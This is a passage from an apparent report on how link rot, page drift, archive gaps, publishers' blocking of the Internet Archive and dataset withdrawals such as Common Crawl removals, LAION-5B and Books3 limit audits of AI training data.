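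Jones and colleagues point out that a reader cannot misinterpret an error message, but cannot tell from a live page alone whether it has changed. This is also a problem for an auditor who wants to know, for example, whether a photographer's site allowed copying in 2021. If the licence page is dead, the auditor will look for an old capture or record the answer as unknown. If the page loads and forbids copying, the auditor may accuse the developer of ignoring a rule that the photographer added in 2024. The error can also favour the developer, for example if a newspaper has since rewritten the article that a model copied.

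Dead links are also easier to account for than drifted pages. An auditor who finds 25 dead pages in a sample of 100 can report on the other 75. But if ten of those 75 have drifted, the auditor doesn't know which ones and may not know that any have.

All this assumes that the auditor has nothing to compare the live page with. If the dataset includes a snapshot of the page's text, the auditor can see what has changed, and a drifted page may then be more useful than a dead one because it often keeps part of the original. The hashes in some address-list datasets give a similar but weaker warning. For an undisclosed corpus, secrecy is still the main obstacle.

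### Whether most edits are trivial

Most edits probably leave a page's main point intact. Jones and colleagues found that three-quarters of pages had changed in some way. Losses were much smaller when people or a language model judged whether the needed information was still there: 4% for the most recent New York Times links and 5.8% for Zhang's usable pages.

Whether an edit is trivial depends on the task. Changing "may" to "may not" in a site's terms would barely affect a similarity score, but it would reverse the answer to a question about permission. Rewording that keeps the facts the same would not matter to a journalist, but it can spoil a membership test. Changes in wording can also affect how accurately models answer questions. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) studied how models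 answer questions about passages that had changed over time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was over 30% lower for the least similar versions than for the most similar ones.

Trivial edits become a smaller part of the problem as pages age, since reviewers found that a quarter of the working New York Times links from 2009 led to pages that no longer had the relevant information.

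None of these studies measured drift in a random sample of pages from a training crawl. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) comes closest. It compares two crawls of South Slavic websites made two years apart, and only about 20% of the texts in the first corpus reappeared in the second. But the comparison was between whole corpora rather than between versions of the page at each address, so a missing text may still be on a page that the second crawl did not visit.

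For now, the New York Times review is probably the best guide to older pages. In Pew's study, 62% of pages from 2013 still worked. If a quarter of those had drifted, as the 2009 links in the Times review had, about 47% of the 2013 pages would still have provided the information an auditor was looking for. The true figure would be lower if journalists choose more durable pages than a crawler does, which they may. The share with exactly the same wording would be lower still.

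## Measurements of how much of the web the archives hold

When a page has disappeared or changed, an auditor's best remaining source is an old capture. Archives hold captures of most of the pages that researchers have looked up, but the share depends heavily on where the list of addresses came from. The counts also include captures that an auditor can't use because they are from the wrong date or lack part of the page.

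### Pew's addresses in the Wayback Machine

Pew gave the Internet Archive the 5.4 million addresses from its link-rot study. They comprise the sample of about a million pages from Common Crawl and a larger number of links from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia. The Internet Archive looked up each address in the Wayback Machine and published the results in April 2026:

| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine |
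|---|---|---|
| Still working | 56% | 18% |
| Dead | 16% | 10% |

The Wayback Machine had 72% of all the addresses and about three-fifths of the dead ones (16 out of 26). The opening summary of the archive's post says the archive has rescued roughly 15% of the dead pages, but that figure is close to the number of rescued pages as a share of all addresses, live and dead.

Coverage was worse for the pages that Pew had drawn directly from Common Crawl. By the Internet Archive's count, 27% of these were dead, and the Wayback Machine had just under half of the dead ones. It had 38% of the dead pages from 2013. The figures imply that it had about two-thirds of the dead links from news, government and Wikipedia pages. That is plausible because someone had chosen to link to those pages, and the Internet Archive follows a feed of Wikipedia edits to find new links.

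The results for recent years are partly circular. Nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the Common Crawl sample were in the Wayback Machine, but the archive points out that it had loaded recent Common Crawl data into its collection. Pew's sample came from the same data, so it can't show how well the Wayback Machine covers recent pages that Common Crawl missed. The 38% for 2013 is probably a better guide to what the archive collects independently, although it may be too low for recent pages because the archive now works much faster.

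An auditor also gains little from finding a Common Crawl capture in both places, because both copies come from the same visit and the second isn't independent evidence of what the site was showing.

The archive describes dead pages missing from the Wayback Machine as "vanished", but this overstates the loss for an auditor working on a corpus built from Common Crawl. Common Crawl fetched every page in its part of Pew's sample, and its WARC files should still contain each page unless it has since removed the capture.

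The Internet Archive relied on status codes without checking the pages' content, so some of the "working" pages are probably soft 404s. It also didn't consult other archives, and doing so might have raised the total a little. Alam and Graham (2025), in *Lost, But Preserved*, searched many archives at once for the Smithsonian Institution's home page and found about 19,000 captures, about 13,000 of them in the Wayback Machine. Few sites are as well known as the Smithsonian's, so other archives probably add much less for an ordinary site.

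### How the choice of addresses affects the result

The same lookup produces very different results for other lists. The Wayback Machine had 96% of the dead links that the archive's staff collected from 2013 New York Times articles. But the staff took those links from archived copies of the articles, and an archive that has saved an article is more likely to have saved the pages it links to. The figure was 100% for the Old Dominion sample because every address in it came from the Wayback Machine's own index.

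The slides for *How much of the Web is Archived?*, a 2011 project, give results for four samples of web addresses. The archived share ranged from 16% to 79%, excluding copies held by search engines. Popular pages were more likely to be archived.

Captures are also spread very unevenly. The 27.3 million addresses that Garg and colleagues sampled had 3.8 billion captures, an average of about 139 each, but one page that exists only as an example for technical documents had more than 590,000. Garapati and Alam (2026), in *Pre-Crawl Prioritization and Seed Classification for Large-Scale Web Archiving*, note that archives repeatedly save some unchanging pages while missing many short-lived ones. They developed a system at the Internet Archive that ranks addresses before a crawler fetches them, mostly by the text of the address. Among other signals, it treats .gov and .edu as trustworthy and .tk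 and .xyz as suspicious. Rules like these keep out a lot of spam, but they could leave an auditor with fewer captures of small, obscure sites, which are a large part of what a training crawl collects.

### Estimating coverage from the overlap between crawls

A lookup can only test addresses somebody already has, so it can't show how many pages the archives missed without anyone noticing. For the web as a whole, that number has no useful definition. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list what share of the open web Common Crawl had captured. Another member, Henry Thompson, put it at zero to quite a few decimal places, because the web is unbounded. For example, an online calendar with a "next month" link can generate new addresses forever.

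Coverage is easier to define for a crawler that stays within a fixed set of sites. Paris and colleagues estimated the share of addresses within the crawler's reach that it collected in 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021. They used the same crawls for their half-life estimate. Each crawl started from about 150 university sites and stopped after roughly 100 million records.

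One model represents the reachable addresses as balls in an urn. The urn contains *N* addresses and each crawl draws *M* of them at random, so the coverage is *c* = *M*/*N*. Each year a share *α* of the addresses survives and new ones replace the rest, which keeps *N* constant.

Consider an address that the first crawl collected. The probability that it is still in the urn *t* years later is *α*ᵗ. If it is, the later crawl has the same chance of drawing it as any other address, which is *c*. The expected share of the first crawl that reappears in the later one is therefore:

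*c* × *α*ᵗ

Paris and colleagues could not observe *c* or *α* directly, so they estimated both from the overlaps between crawls. The logarithm of the overlap is log *c* + *t* log *α*, which is a straight line when plotted against the time *t*. They fitted a line to the data from every pair of crawls, and it accounted for 95% of the variation. The slope gives *α*. The height of the line at *t* = 0 gives *c*, because two independent random draws from the same urn at the same moment would share a fraction *c* of their addresses. Their estimates were *c* = 0.46 and *α* = 0.73.

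| Years between crawls | Addresses still within reach | Addresses the later crawl collects again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 46% |
| 1 | 73% | 34% |
| 3 | 39% | 18% |
| 5 | 21% | 10% |

After three years, for example, the expected overlap is 0.46 × 0.73³, or about 18%. The overlap halves when 0.73ᵗ = 0.5, so the half-life is log 0.5 / log 0.73, or about 2.2 years.

Absence from a later crawl does not prove that a page is gone. A crawl three years later fails to collect 82% of the original addresses, but about a quarter of those are still reachable.

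The estimate of 46% depends on strong assumptions, including that each crawl is a fresh random draw. But the crawler started from the same universities each time and worked outwards, so it probably kept finding the same well-linked pages. That would raise the overlaps and make coverage look higher than it was. If it raised every overlap by half, the line would have the same slope and the true coverage would be about 31%. Paris and colleagues check for this kind of bias by measuring how far each pair falls from the line, but that would not reveal a bias that affected all pairs equally.

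The model also gives every address the same chance of surviving. If some pages are stable and others disappear quickly, overlap falls steeply at first and then levels off, so a straight line fitted to the logarithms tends to start too low and underestimate coverage. It isn't clear which error is larger. When Paris and colleagues fitted a separate line for each starting crawl, estimated coverage rose over the period, so 46% is an average. They match addresses rather than text, so a page whose content has completely changed still counts as collected again.

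### Why the German result does not apply to Common Crawl

Common Crawl has no fixed set of sites, so there is no obvious *N*, and it doesn't draw pages at random. It describes each monthly crawl as a sample that it deliberately varies over time while still copying popular pages often. It returns less often to pages that rarely change. According to a message in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, it takes links from sitemaps, which are sites' published lists of their own pages, only for domains that it considers important.

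These choices would distort the model in opposite directions, because frequent visits to popular pages raise the overlap between crawls while skipping unchanged pages lowers it. A low overlap might mean that Common Crawl covers little of the web, or only that it chose not to fetch the same pages again. Paris and colleagues leave applying the model to Common Crawl for future work.

Common Crawl publishes the overlaps between its crawls, measured by Jaccard similarity. When it compares hashes of the content instead of addresses, the overlaps are only about the size of the method's 1% error. Very few pages recur byte for byte, partly because the crawler avoids unchanged pages and presumably also because trivial changes alter the hash.

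An auditor studying one site therefore has to search many crawls. One site owner, writing in Search Engine Journal, found 42 of the site's 97 pages in the July 2026 crawl. One article was in only one of the last 12 crawls, where, like the crème brûlée recipe, it appeared under an address with tracking codes. An auditor who searched only the other 11 could have concluded that Common Crawl had never copied the article.

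### Captures from the wrong date

An archive may have captured a page many times, but not on the day a developer's crawler fetched it. Suppose the crawler fetched a news article on 10 May, and an archive captured the article on 3 March and 20 June. If the two captures match, the crawler almost certainly received the same text. Jones and colleagues applied this test to cited pages. If the captures differ, the crawler may have received either version or one that no archive has.

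A server's reply can include a Last-Modified header giving the time the file last changed. If the June capture has a header dated 15 April, the June version was already online on 10 May, and the auditor can ignore the March one. Many pages lack this header because the server generates them for each visitor, and when the header is present, its date is sometimes wrong.

The Wayback Machine can also show a different capture from the one an auditor requested. If it can't supply the requested capture, it redirects the browser to the nearest one in time. In November 2017, Aturban, Klein and colleagues requested an August 2008 capture of one site's home page and received it, as they report in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023). When they made the same request in December, the archive redirected them to a February 2009 capture with different content. An auditor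 who saves only the requested address could therefore cite the wrong version.

### Pages assembled from several dates

A web page usually consists of an HTML file and dozens of separate images, style sheets and scripts. An archive's crawler often collects these at different times. When someone opens the archived page, the archive combines the HTML with the capture of each other file that is nearest in time, and labels the whole page with the date of the HTML.

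*A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecast that the Internet Archive captured on 9 December 2004. The archived page combines icons for cloud and a chance of rain with a satellite picture of clear skies. The archive captured the picture nine months after the forecast. The page has 128 parts. The archive had no copy of 34 of them, and the capture dates of the rest span 8.3 years.

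A late capture is not necessarily wrong, since a logo may stay the same for years. Ainsworth and colleagues use the Last-Modified header to decide:

- If the archive captured an image after the page, but the image had last changed before the page's capture, the image belongs there.
- If the image changed after the page's capture, it provably does not belong.
- If the archive captured the image after the page and there is no Last-Modified date, they consider it probably wrong.
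- If the archive captured the image before the page, it may have changed in between, and its status usually remains uncertain.

The same team then tested archived copies of 4,000 addresses, using one capture a month. *Evaluating the Temporal Coherence of Archived Pages* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) reports that an average archived page had 76% of its parts. It also reports that at least 5% of pages had a part that provably did not belong, but the 5% is actually the average proportion of such parts within a page, so the share of pages affected could be much higher. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) reports that, overall, at most 38.7% of the pages were consistent in time and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Filling gaps from other archives made pages slightly more complete but less consistent.

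These results are less serious for training data than they sound. A text corpus generally takes its text from the HTML file, which has one capture date, so a wrong satellite picture does not affect it. The studies also did not establish how many of the mismatches would matter to a reader.

The mismatches matter much more for datasets of images and captions. The caption comes from the HTML and the picture is a separate file, so an archive can show a caption from 2021 beside a picture from 2023, even though no visitor ever saw the two together. An auditor has to check when the picture itself was captured.

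Archives can also miss text that a script loads after the page opens. Garg and colleagues point out that the archived HTML of a Twitter page often contains only the page's basic structure, and the posts are missing unless the archive also captured the data that the script requested. Alam and Graham list script-heavy pages among the main obstacles to archiving, along with logins, paywalls and the blocking of automated visitors.

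Replaying a script may not reproduce what it did originally, either. For *Web Execution Bundles* (2025), researchers counted how often scripts on 8,479 sites called certain browser functions. When they replayed the sites from WARC files, only 54% of the counts matched those from the live visit, compared with 93% for a new recording format. They blame the lack of network delays during replay, which makes some scripts act earlier than on the live site. The visible text may still be the same when the counts differ, but the mismatches mean that a WARC file is a better record of what the server sent than of what the page did in a browser.

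### Replays that change from day to day

The same capture can look different each time someone opens it. Aturban and colleagues downloaded each of 16,627 captures from 17 public archives 39 times over about 14 months. Each time, they combined the hashes of a page's HTML, images, scripts and selected headers into a single hash, leaving out the banners that archives add. They found that 88% of the captures gave more than one hash, although they had expected each to give the same hash every time, and 16% gave a new one on every download. For the Wayback Machine alone, 92% gave more than one.

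Many of the causes were harmless, so the 88% figure doesn't mean that archives had rewritten that share of their pages. The combined hash changes whether a page is missing one icon or has a rewritten article. On a page from the US Fish and Wildlife Service, a script chose one of three banner pictures at random. One archive used an outside security service that disguised email addresses differently on each visit. Other captures changed because of temporary errors or because an archive had updated its software.

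In one case, the researchers changed an archived page by viewing it. They opened a 2014 capture of a music article in November 2017, and one of its images was missing. Their request prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live web, and the next day it appeared in the 2014 page. This helps ordinary readers, but an auditor could mistake the image for something the archive saved in 2014.

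The instability makes it hard for an outsider to prove that an archive's copy has stayed the same. In 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with her old blog or its archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies, but Aturban and colleagues point out that its case would have been stronger if an independent service had been checking them.

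Hashing the stored file avoids most of these problems. Common Crawl lets anyone download its WARC files, so other people can later repeat an auditor's hash calculation for a capture. The Internet Archive does not generally offer its WARC files for download. Its index includes a hash for each original capture, but the hash depends on whether the server sent the content compressed, so two captures of the same text can have different hashes.

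### What an archive can prove about a training crawl

The evidence is strongest when a corpus came from Common Crawl and its entries identify the captures. The WARC file is then the training crawler's own record of the visit, so the auditor can read what the server sent, except for anything the crawler cut off. The archived copy and the training copy have the same date, and problems with replaying archived pages don't matter because the auditor can read the HTML directly.

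If the developer used its own crawler, an archive can show only what the site sent to a different visitor, usually on a different day. Matching captures from shortly before and after the developer's visit are good evidence of what the page contained in between, but the site may have sent the developer's crawler something different. Aturban and colleagues warn that a server can recognise an archive's crawler and send it special content. A server could do the same to a developer's crawler. A capture also can't show that the developer's crawler visited the page. That requires the site's server logs or the developer's own records, which are usually secret.

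For an image dataset published as a list of web addresses, an auditor needs an archived copy of each image from around the time the developer downloaded it. If the copy matches the hash in the list, it is the file the dataset's publisher saw, but the developer may have received a different one.

A dated capture is good evidence that a text was public by a certain day, which is sometimes all an auditor needs. A missing capture is much weaker evidence that the text was not public, because the archive may never have found the page or may have skipped it as unimportant. Publishers that block archives are making such gaps more common.

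## Publishers' blocking of archives, and removals from public datasets

Most of the losses described so far come from neglect or ordinary editing. Since 2025, though, many publishers have blocked archives from saving their pages because they fear AI companies will train on the copies. Rights holders and child-protection bodies have also pressed for material to be removed from public datasets, and sometimes for whole datasets to be taken down. They often have good reasons, but the removed material is also evidence of what models learned from.

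### News sites and the Wayback Machine

The discussion site Reddit blocked the Wayback Machine in 2025 over concerns about AI (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a journalism research group at Harvard University, reported that The New York Times, The Guardian and the newspaper chain USA Today Co. were also limiting the archive's access to their content.

In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, reporters Deck and Tameez (2026) describe two attempts to count such sites. For the January count, they searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites for rules against four crawlers associated with the Internet Archive. They found such rules on 241 sites, about a fifth of the total, and USA Today Co. owned about 80% of those. By May, their count had reached 382 sites in ten countries. Nearly all were in the United States, and 342 were local news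 outlets.

The blocking has clearly spread, but the two counts are a poor measure of how fast. In May the reporters searched for seven crawler names instead of four and added sites missing from the original database, so some of the 141 extra sites may already have had blocking rules in January. There were also far fewer separate decisions than sites, because many of the sites belong to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper publishers.

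A rule in robots.txt does not always mean a missing capture either. The file is only a request, and a rule against a named crawler has no effect on crawlers with other names. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that the archive does not use the names "ia_archiver", "ia_archiverbot" or "ia_archiver-web.archive.org". Deck and Tameez still count rules against the last of these, because publishers who write them believe they are blocking the archive. A site that bans only that name may not have prevented any captures. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites were blocking the archive, but this figure is doubtful for the same reason, because the analysis behind it looked for rules against "ia_archiverbot".

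Robots.txt files also omit some real restrictions. According to WIRED, The Guardian allows the archive's crawler but excludes its content from the archive's API (the interface through which programs request data) and its articles from the Wayback Machine's public pages. This is probably less harmful in the long run than blocking the crawler, because if the archive has the captures, it could show them again one day, whereas nobody can go back and capture a page that has since changed. For now, an outside auditor who searches the archive can't tell whether a page is hidden or was never captured.

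Nobody appears to have published a newer count by the start of December 2026, so it is unclear whether the number of sites kept rising through the autumn.

### Whether the archive is a back door

Publishers argue that an archived copy escapes the controls on the original. The New York Times can block an AI company's crawler from its own site, but its robots.txt file does not govern crawling at the Internet Archive, which may hold the same article. Nick Heer, a developer quoted by Nieman Lab, makes this point while regretting the result. According to MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*, a Times spokesperson complained of "unfettered access" to its journalism. A newspaper that hopes to sell licences to AI companies has an interest in closing off a free supply. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) reports a different reason from the Baltimore Banner,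 which worried that chatbots would cite the source of its articles improperly.

There is little evidence so far that AI companies have used this route, and no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that one took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Guardian's Robert Hahn, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*, thought the archive's API was an obvious target but considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky" because its data is less well structured. The archive also limits bulk downloading, monitors bots with Cloudflare's help, and permits only scholarly and research use. The lack of confirmed cases proves little, though, because developers rarely disclose where they got a given article.

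Archivists answer that publishers are giving up something valuable to guard against an unproven risk. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocking to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. Publishers can archive their own work, but readers need an outside copy to check whether a publisher has quietly revised a story. Local news is especially likely to be lost because so many outlets close. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in New York State, wrote in a petition with more than 200 signatures that the work depends heavily on old articles from outlets that have closed or barely function. Publishers can fairly reply that preserving an article doesn't require showing it free to everyone.

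The effect of a block on an audit depends on when the developer collected its data. A block that began in 2025 does not erase earlier captures, so the evidence about a 2021 crawl mostly survives unless the archive hides it. Blocks mainly hinder audits of models trained on newer articles. The publisher and the AI developer may hold the only dated copies of some of these articles, and they could be on opposite sides of a lawsuit. Two of the chains limiting the archive, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing, are already suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

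Publishers' blocks on crawlers should be better recorded than the articles they cover. A crawler that obeys robots.txt has to fetch the file to check whether it is blocked, and Common Crawl keeps its copies of these files.

### The dispute over Common Crawl

Publishers have a stronger case against Common Crawl, because AI developers have certainly trained on its data. The New York Times said in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early large language model. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Common Crawl agreed to remove the newspaper's articles and confirmed a request from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark.

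On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic reported that articles from both groups were still in the archive, and that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers. The Atlantic has a stake in the matter, since it has sent Common Crawl its own opt-out request. In *Setting the Record Straight*, published the same day, Common Crawl's executive director denied lying and said that Common Crawl could not edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity (Skrenta, 2025). Instead, it left the affected addresses out of later crawls and made them inaccessible through its public tools and indexes.

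Skrenta effectively concedes in his reply that the old pages are still in the files. The remaining dispute is over what Common Crawl told publishers and whether it should delete the pages.

Two trade bodies took this up in 2026. One of them, the News/Media Alliance, complained in its *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026) that some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. It asked Common Crawl to delete publishers' content promptly on request and to forbid the use of its archive for AI. The letter came with a long list of domains to add to the opt-out registry, including those of CNN, NBC and USA Today, as well as allrecipes.com, the American sister of the site that published the crème brûlée recipe.

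In June Digital Content Next, which represents many large American publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. According to Tobitt, the group alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was following removal instructions, but said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The group's lawyers were considering whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

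### What a removal request changes

Skrenta's account implies that a request has very different effects in different places:

| Where an auditor looks | After Common Crawl acts on a request |
|---|---|
| Later crawls | No new captures of the site |
| The public search tool | "No captures", even if older captures exist |
| WARC files from earlier crawls | The old captures are still there |
| Corpora that others built from those files | The extracted text is still there |

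A search of Common Crawl that returns "no captures" does not prove that an article is absent from the dataset. An auditor who gets this result for a 2019 newspaper article might conclude that an AI developer must have found it elsewhere. But the article may have been in Common Crawl all along, and the developer may have downloaded it with everything else.

Hiding the entries therefore hampers auditors more than it hampers AI developers. An auditor usually wants one page and needs an index to find it. Developers building a large corpus can process every file in a crawl without an index, so they will still collect the hidden pages unless they filter them out. Skrenta warns that the search tools are not meant to confirm whether Common Crawl has removed an address, but a user who sees only "no captures" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A notice reading "withheld at the owner's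 request" would solve most of the problem.

An auditor should check Common Crawl's opt-out registry before trusting an empty search result. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the registry to alert users to the legal requests it had received, and by June 2026 a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covered more than 900 news sites. If a site is in the registry, the auditor has to check the WARC files to find out whether Common Crawl copied a page. The October 2026 crawl holds about 400 terabytes of uncompressed content, so searching all of it is a big job. The search is much easier if the page is in a corpus like FineWeb, because its entry there identifies the right WARC file.

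These files can be edited, despite the claim that nobody can do it, but editing them would take a lot of work and cause other problems. A WARC file stores captures one after another, and a program could write a new version with one of them left out. But every capture after the omitted one would shift, so their positions in the index would be wrong, and the file would no longer match any cryptographic hash researchers had recorded for it. Common Crawl would have to repeat this across an archive of many petabytes.

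The News/Media Alliance points out that Common Crawl's terms of use nonetheless allow it to remove any content at any time. According to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*, the Dutch anti-piracy agency BREIN has announced that Common Crawl was removing more than two million Dutch news articles. That is hard to reconcile with Skrenta's reply, unless BREIN meant removal from the indexes. An auditor who needs one of those articles should check the files instead of relying on either statement.

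Common Crawl was still publishing monthly crawls in autumn 2026. As of late November, no headline on its blog announced a change in how it handles removals. It had also put a copy of its April crawl on Hugging Face, so fully deleting material from that crawl would now mean removing it from both places.

The publishers' best argument for deletion is that the harm continues. Every new developer can download ten years of the publishers' articles for free, and an opt-out that applies only to future crawls does not prevent this. They also object to having to opt out at all, since copyright normally requires users to ask permission first. Common Crawl replies that it serves researchers in many fields and that its small team cannot quickly delete material on this scale.

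Deleting the old captures from Common Crawl would not remove publishers' articles from existing corpora or from the models trained on them, and it would destroy the clearest public record that Common Crawl had supplied those articles. Publishers might later need that record themselves. Restricting who can download the captures would meet much of their complaint and preserve the evidence, but it would end the open access that lets anyone carry out an audit.

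### LAION-5B

The case for withdrawing LAION-5B, the list of 5.85 billion image addresses and captions, was much stronger. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline.

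Thiel used the safety scores that LAION had published with the links to find likely candidates. Much of the checking relied on PhotoDNA, a tool that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a PhotoDNA fingerprint still matches after someone has resized a picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the results, so the researchers did not have to look at the images themselves.

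Child-protection bodies see an address list like this as partly a directory of abuse images. Anyone who downloads the whole dataset may download illegal images, and every new copy harms the children in them again. Training on such images may also help a model produce new ones. Ordinary audits can be done without public access to the links to these images.

But Thiel could find the images only because LAION had published its list. Undisclosed datasets may contain the same pictures, and nobody outside the companies that hold them can run the same check. If only open datasets lead to scandal and withdrawal, developers have one more reason to disclose nothing. This is a serious objection to relying on withdrawal alone. It supports also giving qualified investigators access to closed datasets, but it doesn't justify leaving the links online.

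LAION reissued the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, after comparing its list with material from the Canadian centre, Stanford and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. LAION noted that many of these links were probably dead already, because such organisations work to get the images taken down. The link rot was intended in this case, but it did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

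The new version is a good substitute for most purposes. An auditor can still use it to study what kinds of pictures and captions went into models trained on LAION-5B. It doesn't help with the question that prompted the withdrawal. LAION could hardly publish the 2,236 removed links separately, because a list of only those links would have been far more dangerous than the original dataset. To find out whether a particular developer downloaded the linked images, an investigator needs the original list, legal authority to handle the material, and the developer's records.

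### Books3

Books3 was a snapshot dataset containing the text of roughly 197,000 books from a pirate library, most of them under copyright. The programmer Shawn Presser released it in 2020, and it became part of the Pile, a widely used training corpus. In August 2023 its main host took it down at the request of the Danish Rights Alliance.

Authors had an even simpler complaint than news publishers. They had not put their books on the open web, and now anyone could download complete copies for free. Presser argued that large companies could assemble such collections in private, and that independent developers needed an open equivalent to compete. That may explain the release, but it gives the authors no reason to accept it.

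Alex Reisner, a writer for The Atlantic, used the open copy to identify the books, and in September 2023 the magazine published a searchable database of about 183,000 of them. This let authors check whether their work was in a dataset that Meta had disclosed using for its first LLaMA model. Anyone who wanted to verify or extend Reisner's work today would have to find an unofficial copy and might infringe copyright by downloading it.

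The removal of Books3 is a smaller loss than the removal of web pages would be, because most of the books are still in shops and libraries. An auditor with the list of titles can obtain a book and test a model on its text. But the edition may differ, and the text will lack the conversion errors in the Books3 copy, which could help show that a model learned from that copy and not another.

A withdrawal does more damage if no such list survives. In August 2024 BREIN took down a Dutch dataset that drew on tens of thousands of books, as well as news sites and film subtitles. Slashdot's *Copyright Group Takes Down Dutch Language AI Dataset* quotes its director, Bastiaan van Ramshorst, as saying it was "very difficult to know" whether AI companies had already used it. Without a catalogue of the contents, or at least hashes of the files, that question is even harder to answer.

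## Attempts to download published training sets again

Anyone who uses a dataset published as a list of image addresses must first download the images, and so learns how many are still available. Few of these users are studying link rot, and they usually mention the missing images only in a sentence about their training data, often without the date of the download. Their counts are still the most direct evidence on whether anyone can rebuild a published training set.

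DataComp is the best-covered dataset. Hong and colleagues explain that its makers downloaded 16.8 billion pictures, filtered them, and in April 2023 released the addresses of the remaining 12.8 billion as CommonPool. Every address had therefore worked while they were building the list. Chou and Alam (2024, *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*) later downloaded two filtered subsets, and Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024, *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*) downloaded a larger one called DataComp-1B. Both teams were testing new ways to train models that match pictures with captions. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025, *How Do Data Owners Say No?*) used the two smallest versions of CommonPool to study how picture owners give or refuse consent. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*)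 needed the pictures so that an AI model could write new captions for them.

A few papers give figures for other datasets. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) describes 2021 copies of CC3M and CC12M, two older lists of captioned pictures. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) gives a rough figure for LAION-5B. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) checked the Google Street View photographs in CityPulse, a dataset about redevelopment in American cities.

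| Dataset | Released | Downloaded or checked | Images available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 2021 | 2.9 of 3.3 million (88%) | *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* |
| CC3M | 2018 | 2023 | 2.9 of 3.3 million (88%) | Carlini and colleagues |
| CC12M | 2021 | 2021 | 10.9 of 12.4 million (88%) | *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | By mid-2023 | About 90% | *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* |
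| DataComp, small filtered subset | April 2023 | October–November 2023 | 87.3% | Chou and Alam |
| DataComp, medium filtered subset | April 2023 | October–November 2023 | 88.4% | Chou and Alam |
| DataComp-1B | April 2023 | Unknown, by late 2024 | 1.12 of 1.39 billion (81%) | Chun and colleagues |
| CommonPool, small | April 2023 | Unknown, by 2025 | 9.8 of 12.8 million (77%) | Lee and colleagues |
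| CommonPool, medium | April 2023 | Unknown, by 2025 | 98.3 of 128 million (77%) | Lee and colleagues |
| DataComp, part of the list | April 2023 | Up to 3 April 2026 | 282.9 of 371.8 million (76%) | Oh and colleagues |
| CityPulse | January 2024 | August 2026 | 4,526 of 8,846 (51%) | Tan |

The DataComp figures suggest that images disappear quickly at first and more slowly later. About 12% of the filtered images were missing after six or seven months. At that rate, only about half would have been left after three years, but Oh and colleagues still obtained 76%. The comparison is rough because Chou and Alam's images had passed a quality filter, and Oh and colleagues had worked through only about 40% of their list.

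Some of the images counted as lost early on were probably still online. Any download of millions of files misses some because servers are slow or overloaded. This may be why the CC12M copy was already 12% short in the year the dataset was released. It would also fit the CC3M figures, since a 2021 copy and a fresh 2023 download both had about 2.9 million images.

The 81% figure for DataComp-1B may be too low. Chun and colleagues report that the list contains about 148 million repeated addresses, but removing duplicates from their 1.121 billion working addresses eliminated only about 3 million. They had probably already excluded most repeats from the working total, but not from the full 1.39 billion. Without repeats, the list has about 1.24 billion addresses, of which about 90% worked.

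CityPulse lost far more, nearly half of its photographs in just over two and a half years. It lists identifiers for photographs that Google holds instead of ordinary web addresses, so one company's decisions can affect the whole dataset at once. Google's terms also forbid redistributing the pictures, which rules out publishing an archived copy. A dataset of videos or social media posts has the same weakness if it lists only a platform's identifiers.

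These rates are already too low for anyone who needs an exact copy. Cooper (2024) concludes in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that link rot makes LAION-5B impossible to reproduce in full.

### Dead links, refusals and rejected files

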